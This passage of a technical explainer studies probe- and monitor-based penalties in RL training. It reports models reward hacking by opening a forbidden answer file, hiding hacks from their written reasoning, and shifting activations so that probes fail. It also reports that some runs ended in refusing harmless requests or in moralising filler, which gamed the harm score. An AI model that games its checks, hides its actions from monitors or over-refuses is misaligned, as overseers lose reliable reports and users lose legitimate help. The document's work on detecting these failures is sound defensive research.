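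The AUROC, a common measure of a probe, would not detect a uniform shift in the probe's scores. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves it unchanged. A reviewer therefore also needs the share of examples above the working threshold, and should score ordinary text too, where a shift would show that the probe's scale has moved.

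#### What the models did instead

The method worked well on honesty. Libon and colleagues used 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question.

On harmful requests, the models gave less help but explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses at the chosen checkpoints. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish. Other responses looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A developer trying to preserve clear refusals would count most of these responses as failures, even though the harm score was low.

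Harmfulness and dishonesty both stayed detectable after training. New linear probes fitted to the trained models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 to 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). Detection was much weaker on the MASK prompts, at 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Most of that weakness existed before training, but it means that the probes were least reliable on the prompts that measured honesty.

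### What refitting can repair

Libon and colleagues refitted each probe on the current model's activations for the same labelled texts. This corrects for changes in the activations but adds no examples of new behaviour, so the probe may still miss unfamiliar ways of misleading the user. Covering these requires newly labelled responses from the current policy.

Refitting also complicates the comparison with the reference model, because the old and new readouts make different mistakes. A developer can correct for this by labelling a sample by hand and measuring each readout's hit rate h and false-positive rate f on the model it will read. If the readout reports a rate m, the true rate is about

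$$p=\frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose the refitted classifier catches only 75% of admissions and wrongly flags 5% of other responses. If the policy still admits hints 80% of the time, the measured rate will be 61%, compared with the 73% that the original classifier measured for the reference model. Without the correction, the policy would be penalised for a 12-point fall even though its rate of admission had not changed.

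Very frequent refitting may hide a feature from linear probes without removing it. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they recomputed the direction often, linear probes could no longer detect the feature, but the network still used it and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. This result comes from a single run. In their language-model runs on harmfulness, a nonlinear probe improved AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 over a linear one.

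### Scoring with a frozen model

A developer can avoid refitting the probe by applying it to a frozen model that processes the policy's text, as in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. Fel and colleagues tested this in RL, using the probe's score as part or all of the reward.

In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown puzzles. The target number was in a file that the prompt told the model not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score for prohibited actions almost eliminated this, and the model went on to solve 96% to 98% of puzzles without opening the file. (The target was always the lowest number in a range given by the prompt, so some of these solutions may depend on noticing that pattern.)

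The score worked whether it came from the policy's own activations or from a frozen model, which in this experiment was a separate 35-billion-parameter model. But when the gradient passed through the policy's activations, the original probe's accuracy at recognising prohibited actions fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other versions its accuracy was 87% to 90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

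The harmfulness experiment used Libon and colleagues' setup, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. Its score was the entire reward, and the KL penalty on ordinary prompts stayed on. In the table, "safe prompts answered" refers to harmless requests that look dangerous. Each trained model comes from a single run.

| Model and training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered (%) | Original probe's AUROC |
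|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, refitted probe in the loss | 0.16 | 98 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen scorer in the reward | 0.01 | 80 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen scorer, 400 updates | 0.01 | 40 | 0.85 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98 | 0.87 |
| Llama, refitted probe in the loss | 0.19 | 90 | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen scorer in the reward | 0.01 | 86 | 0.85 |
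| Llama, frozen scorer, 1,000 updates | 0.01 | 58 | 0.86 |

For the shorter runs, Fel and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that kept 95% of general ability and answered at least 80% of these safe prompts. Mistral with the frozen scorer answered only 67% of the safe prompts not used for this choice, down from 91% before training.

The longer runs kept an almost perfect harm score, and the original probe still worked. But the answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising or chains of refusal phrases. The KL penalty did not prevent this, probably because it covered ordinary instructions, while the damage occurred on requests that were dangerous or looked dangerous.

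### Whether to freeze or refit

A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, but training can lead the policy to write text unlike anything the developer used to check the scorer. Those checks then no longer show how accurate the scorer is on the policy's output. Refitting a probe as the policy changes keeps it current, but the probe is then no longer a fixed standard, and the developer has to keep checking its error rates.

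Fel and colleagues' results suggest that freezing the model matters less than whether the gradient passes through the policy's activations. When they used a probe on the policy's own activations only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. They also took a training loss that relied on a frozen model and added a term whose gradient passed through the policy's activations. That addition alone lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

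*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that adding a probe score to the reward was enough to make the policy's activations shift away from the probe, even with a KL penalty on throughout. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and ten seeds each. The policies first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and the activations shifted later, once hacking was common. In Fel and colleagues' Countdown runs, hacking disappeared within about ten updates, which might explain why their probe held up better. But in the coding environment, a probe trained on that environment's own hacks also lost accuracy on new seeds, even though it kept hacking down. Putting the score in the reward therefore reduces the risk to the probe but does not remove it.

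In the same experiments, a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random errors, unlike a consistent blind spot, have no pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

Running the policy and the frozen copy on the same responses can show why a probe misses bad behaviour. Suppose a person has confirmed the behaviour in 100 responses. If the original probe flags 85 of them from the frozen copy's activations but only 30 from the policy's, the probe no longer fits the policy. If it flags 30 from both, the behaviour has taken a form that the probe does not cover.

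Since each approach has a different weakness, a developer can train with a frozen scorer and use refitted readouts only for review. These readouts should not affect the reward or the choice of checkpoints, because either use would put them under the same optimisation pressure as the training signal.

### A parallel from Google

Google has described a similar gap between measurement and behaviour, though the penalty was not a reference penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect of training on the reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,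 2026).

Over that small run, the frequency of words about hacking fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

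A count of hacking terms would have shown a large improvement. UK AISI saw unmentioned hacks under an ordinary KL penalty too, so a reviewer should judge the model's actions separately from what it wrote about them.

### A review procedure

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Measure the behaviour in another way. If the penalty uses a classifier, have people label a sample, or compare answers with and without the hint. The sample has to be large enough to support the conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a ranking from 36 examples that changed when he expanded the test to 500. Even 300 responses with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of 1%.

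2. Refit the readout on newly labelled responses from the trained policy. Fel and colleagues suggest an order for readouts based on activations: the original probe, a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe at the same layer, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model. The step at which detection returns helps to show what changed. If only the separate model detects the behaviour, it is visible in the text but the reviewer has not found it in the policy's activations.

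3. Test behaviours that the penalty does not protect. For a penalty on refusals, these include harmless requests that look dangerous, since a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. Average test scores are not enough, because Mistral kept 98% of its general ability at the checkpoint where it answered only 67% of unseen safe prompts. The review should also count broken text as a failure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* does this by treating a run as failed if its correctness drops below half the base model's.

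4. Train for longer than the planned run and test checkpoints along the way. After 50 updates, the frozen scorer looked like a clear success with a moderate cost in refusals. The serious loss of usefulness appeared in the runs of 400 and 1,000 updates.

5. Compare with control runs that have no penalty and with runs that have a full-distribution KL penalty, using the same seeds. If the behaviour does not drift without a penalty, the targeted penalty has not shown that it protects anything. If full KL protects the behaviour equally well at the same task performance, the extra readout may not be worth building. A penalty on a random direction is another useful control. In the Countdown experiment, it led to as much hacking as no penalty at all.

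Each condition needs to be run with several seeds. Fel and colleagues also tried discarding every attempt that opened the forbidden file, which prevented hacking in only one of three seeds. A developer who had run only that seed would have concluded that the method worked.

6. Remove the penalty and continue training on the same data. Compare how quickly the behaviour changes with how quickly it changed in the run that never had a penalty. If it changes faster, the penalised model was probably already close to the unwanted behaviour.

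### What each failure looks like in the logs

Verma lists rising reward with falling evaluation scores among his symptoms, and recommends first checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour. With a targeted penalty, the component to distrust is the penalty, because it can stay close to zero in all the cases below.

| Failure | What the logs show | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
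| The readout no longer fits the model | Scores shift on ordinary text too, or the size of the activations grows | The original readout gives different scores to the same text in the policy and the frozen copy, and a refitted one detects the behaviour again |
| The behaviour takes a form the readout does not cover | The task reward rises while a separate measure of the behaviour gets worse | Refitting on the old examples does not help, but refitting on new ones does |
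| The text satisfies the scorer without being useful | Responses repeat themselves or reach the token limit, and the model refuses more harmless requests | People read a sample, including responses with the best scores |
| The model stops mentioning what it does | Words about the behaviour become rarer, but signs of it in the final answers do not | A judge scores the answers without seeing the reasoning |
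| The penalty only delays the change | The separate measure holds steady at first and worsens late in training | A longer run, or further training without the penalty, brings the behaviour back |
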